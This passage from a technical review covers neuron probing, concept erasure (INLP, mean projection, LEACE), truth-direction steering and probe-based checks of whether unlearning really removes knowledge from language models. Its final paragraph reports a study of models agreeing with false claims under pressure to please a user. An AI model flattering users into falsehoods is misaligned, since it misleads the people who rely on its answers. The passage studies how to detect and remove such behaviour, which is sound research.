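The choice of reference also affects which neurons score highest. When the reference included fewer kinds of position, typically only 73% to 87% of the carriers stayed the same. Correcting the mismatch in neighbouring code between A and B moved the profile of "for" by 2.95 noise units and that of "with" by 5.50. Prompt length affected more than half of the neurons for "with". The noise unit is too small for judging how well the results would generalize to new kinds of loop, because both draws use the same eight cores. Wilam resamples the cores to get wider margins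 of error, but even these were too narrow for 33 of the 188 elements.

All these results come from one model and one programming language. Wilam argues that the method would work on ordinary language if researchers had a tagger to identify a word's role. For the concept of birds, set A could contain text about robins in gardens, set B text about people called Robin, and set C ordinary prose. A concept such as truth, which has no characteristic word, would need a different kind of set B.

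### A conditional score for a set of neurons

Conditional probing can test whether a group of neurons adds information beyond the wording of a query. No published method seems to combine it with affirmative and negative queries. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* combines minimal pairs with probes, but it analyses layers rather than sets of neurons. Gangloff comes closer, using affirmative and negated statements and comparing only statements about the same object. This holds the object constant, but the probe does not receive the object as a baseline input, and it uses a whole activation vector. The procedure below takes its score from Hewitt and colleagues and its queries from the work on negation.

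Let $B$ contain the query's words and polarity, let $\phi_S$ be the activations of the neurons in a set $S$, and let $Y$ be the concept label. The score is

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\phi_S]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}])$$

The queries must be chosen so that $B$ does not already determine the label. If "robin" always means the bird, the word alone determines the label and every set of neurons scores zero. Using "crane" for both birds and machines helps only if $B$ is limited to that word and the polarity. If $B$ includes the whole sentence, words like "nest" and "steel" reveal which meaning is intended.

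Truth is a better fit, because the same words can make true and false statements. Take sentences of the form "A robin is (not) a bird", with "robin" or "salmon" as the subject and "bird" or "fish" as the category. Let $s$ be 1 for "robin" and −1 for "salmon", $c$ be 1 for "bird" and −1 for "fish", and $p$ be 1 for affirmative and −1 for negated sentences. The truth value is

$$Y = s \cdot c \cdot p$$

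An affine probe on $s$, $c$ and $p$ gives no information about $Y$ when all eight combinations are equally common, so a neuron can add up to 1 bit. A neuron that detects the word "bird" adds nothing. An association neuron, with activation $sc$, also adds nothing, because an affine probe cannot multiply it by $p$. A neuron with activation $scp$ adds the full bit. The conditional score therefore separates a truth neuron from the association neurons that produced false positives in earlier probes. The probe must be affine because a network with a hidden layer could compute $scp$ from the words alone.

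The researcher should rank neurons on one group of queries, train both probes on a second, and measure the score on a third with new subjects. All four versions of a fact belong in the same group. If the same queries were used to choose and test neurons, neurons that ranked high by chance would inflate the score. Comparing the score with those of random sets of the same number of neurons from the same layer shows how unusual it is.

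If $B$ also includes the other neurons, the score measures what $S$ adds to the information that the wording and those neurons already provide. The table shows this for two invented pairs of neurons, assuming that the wording gives no information about the label. In one pair, the neurons are identical and each matches the label 90% of the time. The other pair is the earlier example of $Y + u$ and $u$.

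| Neuron | Bits added to the wording | Bits added to the wording and the other neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two identical neurons | 0.531 | 0 |
| Neuron 1, with activation $Y + u$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neuron 2, with activation $u$ | 0 | 0.5 |

Each identical neuron adds nothing once $B$ contains its copy, although together they provide 0.531 bits. A score of zero with the other neurons in $B$ is therefore no evidence that a neuron lacks the concept, since its information can be redundant. Neuron 2 carries no information about the label, but its score rises from 0 to 0.5 bits when $B$ includes neuron 1, because it helps to cancel the noise in that neuron. The useful score for checking whether a concept survives the removal of $S$ is that of the remaining neurons with only the wording as baseline.

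The credit each neuron gets depends on the order in which the neurons are added. Adding neuron 1 and then neuron 2 gives them 0.5 bits each, while the reverse order gives neuron 2 nothing and neuron 1 the full bit. Averaging over both orders (the Shapley value, from game theory) gives 0.75 and 0.25 bits. With thousands of neurons there are too many orders to try them all, but a random sample of orders gives an estimate of the average.

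Conditioning on every other neuron in a large layer also requires a lot of data. With 6,143 other activations in $B$ and only a few thousand queries, a linear probe can fit the training labels perfectly whether or not $S$ adds anything. The researcher can reduce both problems by grouping strongly correlated neurons, then scoring each whole group against the wording and one representative of each other group. This leaves fewer inputs to fit and stops near-copies from hiding one another's contribution.

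## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A positive conditional score shows that some neurons carry information the wording lacks, but not that any later part of the network reads those neurons. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, both equal to 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the next layer reads only $h_1$. A probe on $h_2$ would be 100% accurate, yet setting $h_2$ to zero would not change any answers. Real networks can also carry information they don't use, as did those that kept track of tense after training on control datasets, where tense never varied.

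To test whether the model uses the information the probe finds, the researcher therefore has to change the activations. Almost any change does some damage, so the researcher also makes a random change of equal size and counts only the difference between the two effects as evidence about the concept.

### Nudging activations with the probe's gradient

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, edited an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and carries its internal state forward. They studied subject-verb agreement. For example, in "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the verb must match "estimate", several words back. They trained probes to predict from the network's state whether the verb should be singular or plural.

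For each test sentence, they ran the network up to the subject and paused it. They then computed the gradient of the probe's error with respect to the activations $h$, took a small step that reduced the error, and let the network continue:

$$h' = h - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}, \qquad \eta = 0.5$$

For a logistic probe with coefficients $w$, predicted probability $p$ and correct label $y$ (0 or 1), this equals $h + \eta\,(y-p)\,w$. The edit moves the activations along the probe's coefficients, and moves them farther when $p$ is farther from $y$.

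The LSTM's accuracy at choosing the right verb form rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. In the example above, the log probability of the wrong form, "suggest", fell from −5.70 to −6.44, while that of "suggests" barely moved. Predictions for other words hardly changed. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that their probes had found features the LSTM uses.

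The edit uses the correct answer, so it shows that later steps respond to this direction, but it doesn't show how much the unedited network depends on it. The experiment also lacked a fair random control, which would push along a random direction, one way for singular subjects and the opposite way for plural ones. Still, random damage is unlikely to raise accuracy by seven points.

### Amnesic probing

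Removing a property tests whether the model needs it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical properties from BERT's representations and measured how well it still predicted words. Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), starts by training a linear classifier to predict the property. It then deletes the direction that the classifier uses. For a single vector of coefficients $w$, the deletion is

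$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

after which $w\cdot h' = 0$ for every input. A new classifier may still find the property along another direction, so INLP repeats both steps until a classifier does no better than the majority baseline.

The table shows the results when BERT could see the word it had to predict, which is why its accuracy was 94% before any directions were removed. The random control removes the same number of directions.

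| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word prediction, random directions removed (%) | Word prediction, property removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
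| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that a probe can decode but BERT doesn't use at this point in the model. The probe's accuracy was far above the majority baseline of about 59%, yet removing the information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues also found almost no rank correlation (0.085) between probe accuracy and the effect of removal, though six properties are too few to establish much.

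A second control gives the correct labels back to the model and retrains its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the drop. Accuracy recovered fully for every property except the finer grammatical ones. It reached 92.7% for fine part of speech but only 73.8% for dependency labels, so INLP had removed other useful information along with the dependency information.

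The effect varied greatly between words. In a version of the experiment that hid the word from BERT, removing information about coarse part of speech cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" in one sentence and "of" with "say" in another.

### Why the two studies disagree

Belinkov contrasts Giulianelli and colleagues, who conclude that probes can identify features the model uses, with Elazar and colleagues, who conclude that probes do not always do so. The two conclusions are logically compatible, but the experiments also differed in ways that made opposite results likely.

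The two studies differ partly in the behaviour they measured. Giulianelli and colleagues measured agreement, which depends directly on number, so an edit to number should affect it. The same edit had little effect on the LSTM's predictions in general. If they had measured only general predictions, as the BERT study did, they might have concluded that the LSTM makes little use of number.

The effect of an edit also depends on the layer where it is made. The BERT results above come from edits at the end of the network, where the only remaining step turns a vector into word probabilities. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word and removed information about phrase boundaries from earlier layers, accuracy fell most for layers 5 to 7. BERT may use phrase boundaries in those layers and no longer use them at the end.

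Finally, a model can respond to a feature without needing it. If a later layer reads two copies of the subject's grammatical number, pushing one copy towards "plural" may change the verb, but deleting that copy may have no effect because the other is enough.

### Erasing a concept with class means

INLP often removes so many directions that its random control becomes meaningless. With the word hidden, it removed 820 directions for dependency labels, but BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so some of those directions were redundant. Removing 820 random directions leaves nothing of the vector, and accuracy was 4.67% with either removal.

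Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the study and found the same problem. For two of three properties, removing random directions did more damage than INLP. They take this as a failure of INLP, but for dependency labels the control removed 779 random directions, enough to erase the whole representation.

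The more basic problem is that a classifier's coefficients may not point in the direction in which the concept changes the activations. In the earlier example of two neurons with activations $Y+u$ and $u$, the label $Y$ affects only the first neuron, but the best linear classifier has coefficients $(1,-1)$, which cancel the noise $u$. Deleting that direction alters both neurons and leaves some information about the label in them.

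| Removal method | Activations afterwards | Can a linear probe still read $Y$? | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nullspace projection | $u+\tfrac{Y}{2},\; u+\tfrac{Y}{2}$ | Yes, with 75% accuracy | 0.5 |
| Two nullspace projections | $0,\; 0$ | No | 3 |
| Mean projection | $0,\; u$ | No | 2 |
| LEACE | $u,\; u$ | No | 1 |

Here the classifier cannot be accurate without the second neuron. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a classifier can also use other features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. If a correlated feature separates those examples, giving it some weight widens the margin. INLP then removes part of that feature too, so a drop in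 performance does not prove that the model was using the concept. Kumar and colleagues present this as a direct objection to amnesic probing.

Mean projection doesn't require training a classifier. It finds the average representation of each class and deletes the direction between that average and the average of the other classes. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also uses class averages but changes the representations as little as possible.

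*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average representation. For a convex loss, a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class average, so if all the averages coincide, the probe can do no better than a constant guess. The $\mathcal{V}$-information about the concept is then zero for affine probes.

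For a concept with two values, the method's formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the class averages, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations. The fraction estimates how much of the concept is present in $x$, and the method subtracts that much along $\delta$. In the example, $\delta = (2,0)$ and the fraction equals $Y/2$, so the method subtracts exactly $Y$ from the first neuron.

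These methods gave Dobrzeniecka and colleagues much clearer results. Each cell shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy after they removed the property, and then after they removed the same number of random directions. Without any removal, accuracy was 94.1%.

| Method | Dependency label (%) | Fine part of speech (%) | Coarse part of speech (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
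| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

The conclusion that BERT uses these properties still holds, but the effect is far smaller. Removing dependency labels causes a drop of 7 to 15 points, not 85. The choice of method can also change where the concept appears to matter. When *LEACE* repeated amnesic probing on BERT for coarse part of speech, the effect was largest at layer 11 with its own method and at layer 6 with INLP. INLP removed 360 dimensions, while the LEACE method removed 17.

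Such small edits make it possible to erase a concept at every layer in turn, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. The researcher erases the concept at one layer, runs the edited activations through the next, and fits a new eraser there. Scrubbing part of speech from LLaMA 30B raised its loss from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte of text, while random erasure had little or no effect on the LLaMA models. In Pythia 12B, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits, higher than the 2.66 bits of a baseline that uses only token frequencies. Losing part of speech should not make a model worse than a baseline that uses no context, so some of the increase in Pythia's loss must have another cause.

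### Adding and subtracting a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model would treat a false statement as true if they moved its activations along a truth direction. To find where to intervene, they ran LLaMA-2-13B on the claim that Chicago is in Canada and swapped in individual activations from the same sentence about Toronto. Swaps at the end of the statement and its full stop moved the answer towards "TRUE", as did swaps at the city's name and the end of the prompt.

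They then gave the model two labelled examples and asked it to label a new statement about the meaning of a Spanish word. They added the direction $\theta$ at the end of false statements and subtracted it at the end of true ones. They scaled each $\theta$ so that adding it changed the probe's output for the average false statement to its output for the average true one.

Let $D$ be the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", averaged over statements. $D^+$ is its value for true statements, $D^-$ for false ones, and $D^-_*$ for false statements after the edit. The normalised indirect effect is

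$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{D^-_* - D^-}{D^+ - D^-}$$

The effect is 0 if the edit does nothing and 1 if it makes the model label false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. For instance, if $D^-$ is −0.6, $D^+$ is 0.8 and the edit raises $D^-$ to 0.1, the effect is 0.7/1.4 = 0.5. A similar formula covers edits in the other direction.

| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
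|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and negations: difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| City statements and negations: logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| City statements and negations: contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text: difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text: logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

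The three kinds of probe trained on city statements classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but their directions had very different effects in the smaller model. The two-neuron example suggests why. Scaled in the same way, the difference of means is $(2,0)$ and the classifier's direction is $(1,-1)$. If a later layer reads only the first neuron, adding the classifier's direction would change that layer's input half as much as adding the difference of means. A weak effect from a classifier's direction is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

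The fourth row of the table is harder to explain, because its direction comes from text that states no facts but still moved the 13-billion-parameter model more than halfway from one answer to the other. For the Spanish statements, truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the 70-billion-parameter model, so part of the apparent effect of truth may be an effect of probability. Negated Spanish statements, for which the correlation is −0.89, would make a better test.

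### Changing selected neurons

Interventions can also target individual neurons. In *Psychological Concept Neurons* (April 2026), Harada and Hamada gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 60 statements from a personality questionnaire and had it name which of five traits, such as extraversion, each statement belongs to. For each trait, they ranked MLP neurons by average precision and selected the top 30%.

To change one trait into another, the researchers set the new trait's neurons to the 99th percentile of their usual activations and the original trait's neurons to the 1st percentile. At layer 16, this moved a probe's reading to the intended trait in more than 80% of cases for some traits, with few shifts to unintended ones. Suppressing the original trait without boosting another mostly scattered the readings across the remaining traits.

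The model's generated labels were harder to control. Even with edits in every layer, the success rate peaked at about 50%, and the model often answered "Extraversion" when the target was a different trait. When Harada and Hamada edited only layer 16, where the probe had responded strongly, the success rate was close to zero.

That contrast is the study's best evidence that changing a probe's output is different from changing the model's behavior. A shift in the probe's output is not surprising after the researcher has overwritten thousands of neurons that feed the representation the probe reads. The study reports no control with random neurons, and it used the same 60 statements to select the neurons and to test the edits. The 50% figure could therefore include effects that have little to do with the traits.

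*NEAT* selects neurons by their effect on the output in the first place. Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, average GPT-2 Large's final representations over 2,000 sentences about a concept and feed the resulting vector back in as an input. They then switch off one neuron at a time and add up the changes in the log probabilities of a list $T$ of words related to the concept:

$$E_j = \sum_{t \in T}\left|\log p_{-j}(t) - \log p(t)\right|$$

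Here $p_{-j}$ is the distribution without neuron $j$. To save time, the method passes each layer's output directly to the final step that produces word probabilities, so the score leaves out any effect that depends on the layers in between.

A version of this score for gender compares the effects on masculine and feminine words. Switching off the top 11 "male" neurons cut the model's accuracy at identifying men in short biographies from 98% to 5%, while its accuracy for women rose from 95% to 99%. Switching off a single "female" neuron cut accuracy for women to 14% and left it at 98% for men. General damage would not produce such opposite effects, so these neurons influence the choice between masculine and feminine words. This test does not establish whether they represent a person's gender or only promote words like "he" and "she".

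The results for hate speech are less convincing. After Kavuri and colleagues switched off ten neurons, the average probability of the correct last word in ten hateful sentences fell to about five in a million. Switching off neurons that the model needs for all text would also produce this result, and the study reports no comparison with random neurons or harmless sentences.

### Objections to interventions

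Methods based on class averages can still remove correlated features. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) imagine a model that uses the verb "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Knowing the verb reveals the number, so erasing all information about number would also erase the verb. They break the correlation by combining the number component from one context with the rest of the representation from another, then measure how much information about number each part carries by itself. LEACE found a single direction that, by this measure, held much of the information about number in English verbs, and moving along it controlled the number of the next word in two models. The same approach did not control grammatical gender in French.

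*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) discusses other ways to protect correlated information. One, called SPLINCE, makes the class averages equal while preserving the covariance between the representation and the label of a chosen task. Another equalises the averages only among examples with the same task label. Both require the researcher to decide in advance which information to protect.

Linear erasure can also leave nonlinear traces. If a neuron's activation is 0 without the concept and 1 or −1 equally often with it, the averages are equal and LEACE changes nothing, but squaring the activation reveals the concept. Later layers are nonlinear and could recover the concept in a similar way, so a model that performs as well as before may still be using it. A loss of performance remains informative. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier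 without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes measuring how complete each removal is. After a perfect removal, a separate validation probe should give every value of the concept equal probability, and its predictions for other properties should stay the same.

Another objection is that edits create activations that the model would never produce, so its reaction may be poor evidence of how it normally works. In the two-neuron example, the activations originally take the values $(2,1)$, $(0,-1)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-2,-1)$. After LEACE they are $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$, neither of which occurred before. Limiting each neuron to its usual range, as Harada and Hamada did, helps only partly, because it is unusual for thousands of neurons to be at their 99th percentile at once. Swapping in activations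 from a real input, as with Chicago and Toronto, keeps each swapped vector realistic, but its combination with the rest of the sentence may not be.

The random control is supposed to account for such disruption, but removing the same number of directions can change the representation by a different amount. Twelve random directions out of 768 contain 1.6% of the variance on average, while the directions that separate parts of speech may contain much more. A fairer control would match the average squared change or erase an unrelated concept that takes up a similar share of the variance.

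Backup pathways can hide a concept's role. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Those layers may have recovered the property from nonlinear traces or from the special tokens at the text's boundaries, which the edit did not change. Harada and Hamada likewise suggest that processing elsewhere in the model counteracted their edits. Concept scrubbing addresses this problem most thoroughly because it erases any linear information about the concept that each layer restores, but the results for Pythia show that editing every layer can also disrupt much else in the model.

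## Testing whether a concept survives its removal

A concept erased from a model's activations stays erased only while the researcher keeps intervening. Pruning, editing and unlearning (training a model to forget something) change the weights, so their effects persist. Developers use these methods to stop models from producing private, copyrighted or dangerous text, and mostly judge the result by the model's output. But a model can stop giving an answer while its activations still encode it. Several recent studies therefore probe a model before and after the change.

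### The old probe and a new one

A researcher can apply the probe trained on the original model, without retraining it, to the changed model. This tests whether the concept is still in the same place and form. Training a new probe on the changed model's activations tests whether a probe of that kind can read the concept anywhere in them.

A probe trained before an edit and one trained after it can disagree completely. Suppose that one neuron carries the label $Y$, which is 1 or −1, another carries noise, and an edit swaps them. The old probe's accuracy falls to chance, while a new probe is perfect. The old probe can also fail when the label stays in the same neuron. If an edit subtracts 3 from the first neuron, the values 1 and −1 become −2 and −4, and the old probe labels every input "no". The two groups are still as far apart as before, so the old probe's AUROC, which depends only on the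 ranking, stays at 1. If the old probe succeeds and the new one fails, the likely cause is poor training or too little data, because the new probe could have learned the old coefficients.

The last layer of an image classifier works like an old probe, and it can fail even when the representations that feed it still contain the concept. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, made networks forget one class of image by changing only this layer. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one method cut accuracy on the forgotten class from 94% to 0% and kept it at 93% on the rest. The representations had not changed, so a new probe trained on them would do as well as before.

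Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that the same gap can exist in a language model. Let $W$ be the matrix that turns the final representation into a score for each word. If moving the representation along a direction $v$ raises every word's score equally, softmax cancels the change and the output stays the same. Now suppose that $v$ changes the scores by at most $\varepsilon$ beyond such a common shift, and that $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ when the secret is $S$. Under some assumptions about noise, the information about $S$ that the output $Z$ reveals in context $C$ satisfies

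$$I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

The information in the representation does not depend on $W$, so it can be large even when $\varepsilon$ is zero. The theorem shows that a model's representation can contain information that its output layer does not use. Experiments are needed to determine whether unlearning has this effect in practice.

### Calculating retention

Suppose a developer trains a model to forget which animals are birds. Each query names an animal, and the probe has to judge whether it is a bird. The test animals don't appear in the probe's training data, so their names alone don't help. In the original model, the conditional information (what the activations add to the wording) is 0.60 bits.

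| Model | Old probe (bits) | New probe (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| After unlearning | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Never trained on the concept | – | 0.10 |

The new probe gives a raw retention of 0.24/0.60 = 40%. The old probe's 0.05 bits suggest that most of the surviving information has changed form. (An old probe can even score below zero, because nobody fitted it to the changed model.)

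The last row explains why 40% is too high. Imagine a model trained in the same way on the same text, minus everything that classifies an animal as a bird. It has still read that robins and sparrows build nests, so its activations may group them together. Given labelled examples, a probe can learn that this group is called "bird". Here it gets 0.10 bits, although the model never learned the concept. Corrected retention takes this score as the zero point:

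$$\text{corrected retention} = \frac{I_{\text{after}} - I_{\text{never}}}{I_{\text{before}} - I_{\text{never}}} = \frac{0.24 - 0.10}{0.60 - 0.10} = 28\%$$

This figure places the changed model on a scale between two reference models. It doesn't mean that the model retains 28% of the birds. It is also uncertain because it combines three estimates. If each had an independent standard error of 0.02 bits, the corrected figure would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the original model scored only 0.12 bits, the denominator would be 0.02 bits and the result would be mostly noise.

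All three models need the same queries, the same kind of probe and the same number of labelled examples. If the researcher picks the best layer for one model, they must do the same for the others. The baseline must also stay fixed. Unlearning may alter a model's layer 0, so if each model's own layer 0 were the baseline, the conditional score could change even if later layers held the same information.

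### How much a never-trained model scores

Gao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 without one of the ten classes, then trained a new linear probe on its representations using images from all ten. The network never predicts the missing class, so its own accuracy on that class is 0%, but the probe recognised 77.35% of that class's images. Features that distinguish the other nine classes are evidently also very useful for distinguishing the tenth, once a probe is trained on labelled examples of it.

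The table compares this network with others that learned the class and then went through unlearning. The last two columns apply the retention formulas to accuracy on the forgotten class, so they are rougher than values calculated in bits.

| Network | Own output (%) | New linear probe (%) | Raw retention | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98 | 94.02 | 100% | 100% |
| Never trained on the class | 0.00 | 77.35 | 82% | 0% |
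| SalUn | 0.00 | 92.57 | 98% | 91% |
| Random-label | 0.00 | 92.49 | 98% | 91% |
| UNSIR | 0.48 | 85.29 | 91% | 48% |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 74.79 | 80% | −15% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.00 | 67.09 | 71% | −62% |

All five methods failed badly when judged by raw retention. SalUn and Random-label, which train the network on random labels for the unwanted class, still fail badly after the correction. SCRUB and NegGrad+ now pass, because a probe finds less about the class in those networks than in one that never saw it.

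Gao and colleagues treat scores below that of the never-trained network as an improvement, and one version of their method lowers the probe's score to 31%. Whether that is better depends on the purpose. The lowest score is best for preventing anyone from building a detector for the class. But if the aim is to undo the influence of certain training data, the target is the never-trained network's score, and a lower one means that unlearning has left its own trace.

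The control's score depends heavily on the probe. Gao and colleagues also assigned each image to the class with the nearest average representation. This way, the never-trained network scored 47.06%, compared with 77.35% under the linear probe, and SCRUB's corrected retention was +18% instead of −15%. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), which also used CIFAR-10, reports linear probe scores of 45.1% for a retrained ResNet-18 and 98.2% for the original. A researcher therefore cannot use another study's control score as a baseline.

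The formula fails when its denominator is negative, which can happen. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the probe recognised the missing class 85.20% of the time in the never-trained network and 75.00% of the time in the original. Part of the problem is measuring accuracy on a single class, because a probe can raise it by assigning more images to that class, at the expense of the others. A score that covers all the classes, such as cross-entropy loss, would penalise those mistakes.

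Retraining a large language model without certain data is usually too expensive. If the model learned the facts in a short final round of training, the researcher can repeat only that round without them, as *Compared to What?* (2026) does. A copy with random weights needs no training, but it lacks the general features that a model trained without those facts would have, so it may set the baseline too low.

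Another substitute is to compare, within one model, facts it saw in training with facts it could not have seen. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with OLMo 2, whose training data are public. In the 32-billion-parameter version, a linear probe scored 78.29% on questions drawn from web pages in the training data and 50.55% on questions about later events. But the probe predicted whether the model's answer was correct, rather than reading the fact itself. The unseen questions were also ones the models had consistently failed in open-ended form, so they may have been harder in other ways. With five worked examples in the prompt, the score on a second set of unseen questions was 70.25%.

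### Pruned neurons and relearned concepts

An early language-model experiment shows how easily relearning a concept can be mistaken for the concept surviving its removal. Lo and colleagues took models trained to label names in text as people, places or organisations, ranked their neurons (the entries of each layer's output vector) by how strongly they responded to place names, and pruned the top half. They then retrained the models on the same task. For DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after pruning, then rose to 0.915 after two passes through the data.

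Lo and colleagues conclude that models quickly recover removed concepts, and warn that pruning may not make a model permanently safe. The warning is reasonable, but the recovery does not show that anything about places survived the pruning. The model could have learned the concept again from the task's English training data, which label 7,140 place names, especially since the original training took only three passes. Showing that surviving information helped would require a comparison with a model that had never learned about places and received the same retraining.

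The pruning was not specific to places either. DistilBERT's F1 fell by 95% on place names and by 96% overall. In DistilGPT2, pruning the place neurons lowered F1 from 0.434 to 0.385, whereas pruning the same number of random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. If DistilGPT2 had depended most on the selected neurons, pruning random ones should have done less harm.

Lo and colleagues also measured where the concept reappeared. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the highest-ranked neurons fell from 22% to 9%, and layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. This suggests that the retrained model detects places earlier. But the measure ranks neurons against one another, so some neurons rank highest even in a model that stores nothing about places. It can show where a concept is in a model, but measuring how much of the concept was retained would require a score in bits or accuracy, taken straight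 after pruning and before any retraining.

### Two explanations for a successful probe

When a new probe works on a model after unlearning, the knowledge may still be there, or the probe may have rebuilt it from general features and its own labelled examples. The second explanation is more plausible if the model was supposed to forget a category such as "bird", whose members have a lot in common, than if it was supposed to forget an invented author's birthday, which nothing else in the model's training implies. If a probe produces the right date for an author absent from the probe's own training data, it must have got the date from the model, unless it made a lucky guess.

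Reisizadeh and colleagues ran a test of this second kind. They trained a new output layer, or probe, on the representations at each layer of an unlearned model, using 80% of the material to be forgotten, and used it to generate answers about the other 20%. The material came from three benchmarks: TOFU (questions about 20 invented authors), MUSE-News (news articles) and WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology). In their MUSE-News example, a question about the year of a party, the model answered 2004 after negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to make unwanted answers less likely. A probe at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

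Across the benchmarks, the probes usually recovered more than appeared in the models' own outputs. The difference was clearest when the task was to continue a news article word for word. NPO had reduced the model's own score on this task from 56.3 to 0.3, but probes at several layers still reproduced a considerable amount of the text.

This is good evidence that a lot of the material survived, but it doesn't show how much. Some answers can be guessed, and parts of a news article can be predicted from its opening, but the study reports no results from a model never trained on the material, which would help measure this. TOFU has 20 questions for each author, so a random split would put most authors in both the training and test sets. The probe could then use what it learned about an author in training to guess a related fact in the test. Splitting by author would prevent this.

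Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, probed for whether a model had memorised a text. They trained a probe to separate memorised passages, such as software licences, from similar passages that the model could not recite, and tested it on a passage left out of its training. They subtracted the accuracy of a second probe, trained to separate two sets of unmemorised passages, from the accuracy of the first. The difference averaged 0.323 across the layers of Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters.

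A copy of Pythia-70M with random weights had an average score of 0.188, almost three-fifths of the trained model's, although it had memorised nothing. The two models differed more in the later layers. The random copy scored highest in the first layer (0.327) and fell to −0.042 in the last, while the trained model reached 0.643 in the fourth layer and still scored 0.241 in the last. The later layers therefore provide better evidence of memorisation than the average does.

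Wording may account for some of the rest. The memorised MIT licence begins "Permission is hereby granted", while its two unmemorised counterparts begin by denying permission and by withholding authorisation. Comparing the licence with either counterpart therefore involves a change of polarity, but comparing the counterparts with each other does not. When Rupa and Andy matched the vocabulary of memorised and control passages, accuracy in the layers after the first was only 64% to 73%. They also built a set from 30 documents in the model's training data, with other real documents as controls. The difference in this set reached 0.413. Their paraphrases cannot explain that result, but texts that a model can recite may also be more predictable than others.

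Their best evidence on unlearning comes from a very small transformer that had memorised nine invented secrets. They trained it to imitate a second model that had never memorised them. The probability of reciting a secret fell to about 0.00003, and the model predicted other text as well as before. A new probe was still 92.2% accurate, compared with 100% before unlearning and at most 66.1% on the model it had imitated. Using accuracy in the retention formula gives

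$$\frac{92.2 - 66.1}{100 - 66.1} = 77\%$$

Because the imitated model is a never-trained control, the probe's own training cannot easily explain the difference. However, the experiment was small, using short strings as secrets and a model with fewer than a million parameters. Rupa and Andy also tested five published unlearning methods on a model with a single secret, and the probe still scored 100% every time. They note that this probe was bound to score highly because it had only one memorised example to learn.

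A successful probe is sometimes desirable. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, aimed to stop two 32-billion-parameter models from agreeing with false claims under pressure. They built query pairs that put the same question in two contexts, for example with and without an instruction to please a user who believes something false. They kept only the pairs in which the model answered correctly in the neutral context and falsely under pressure. They aimed to remove the link between the pressure and the false answer, since the model still needed to know the facts.

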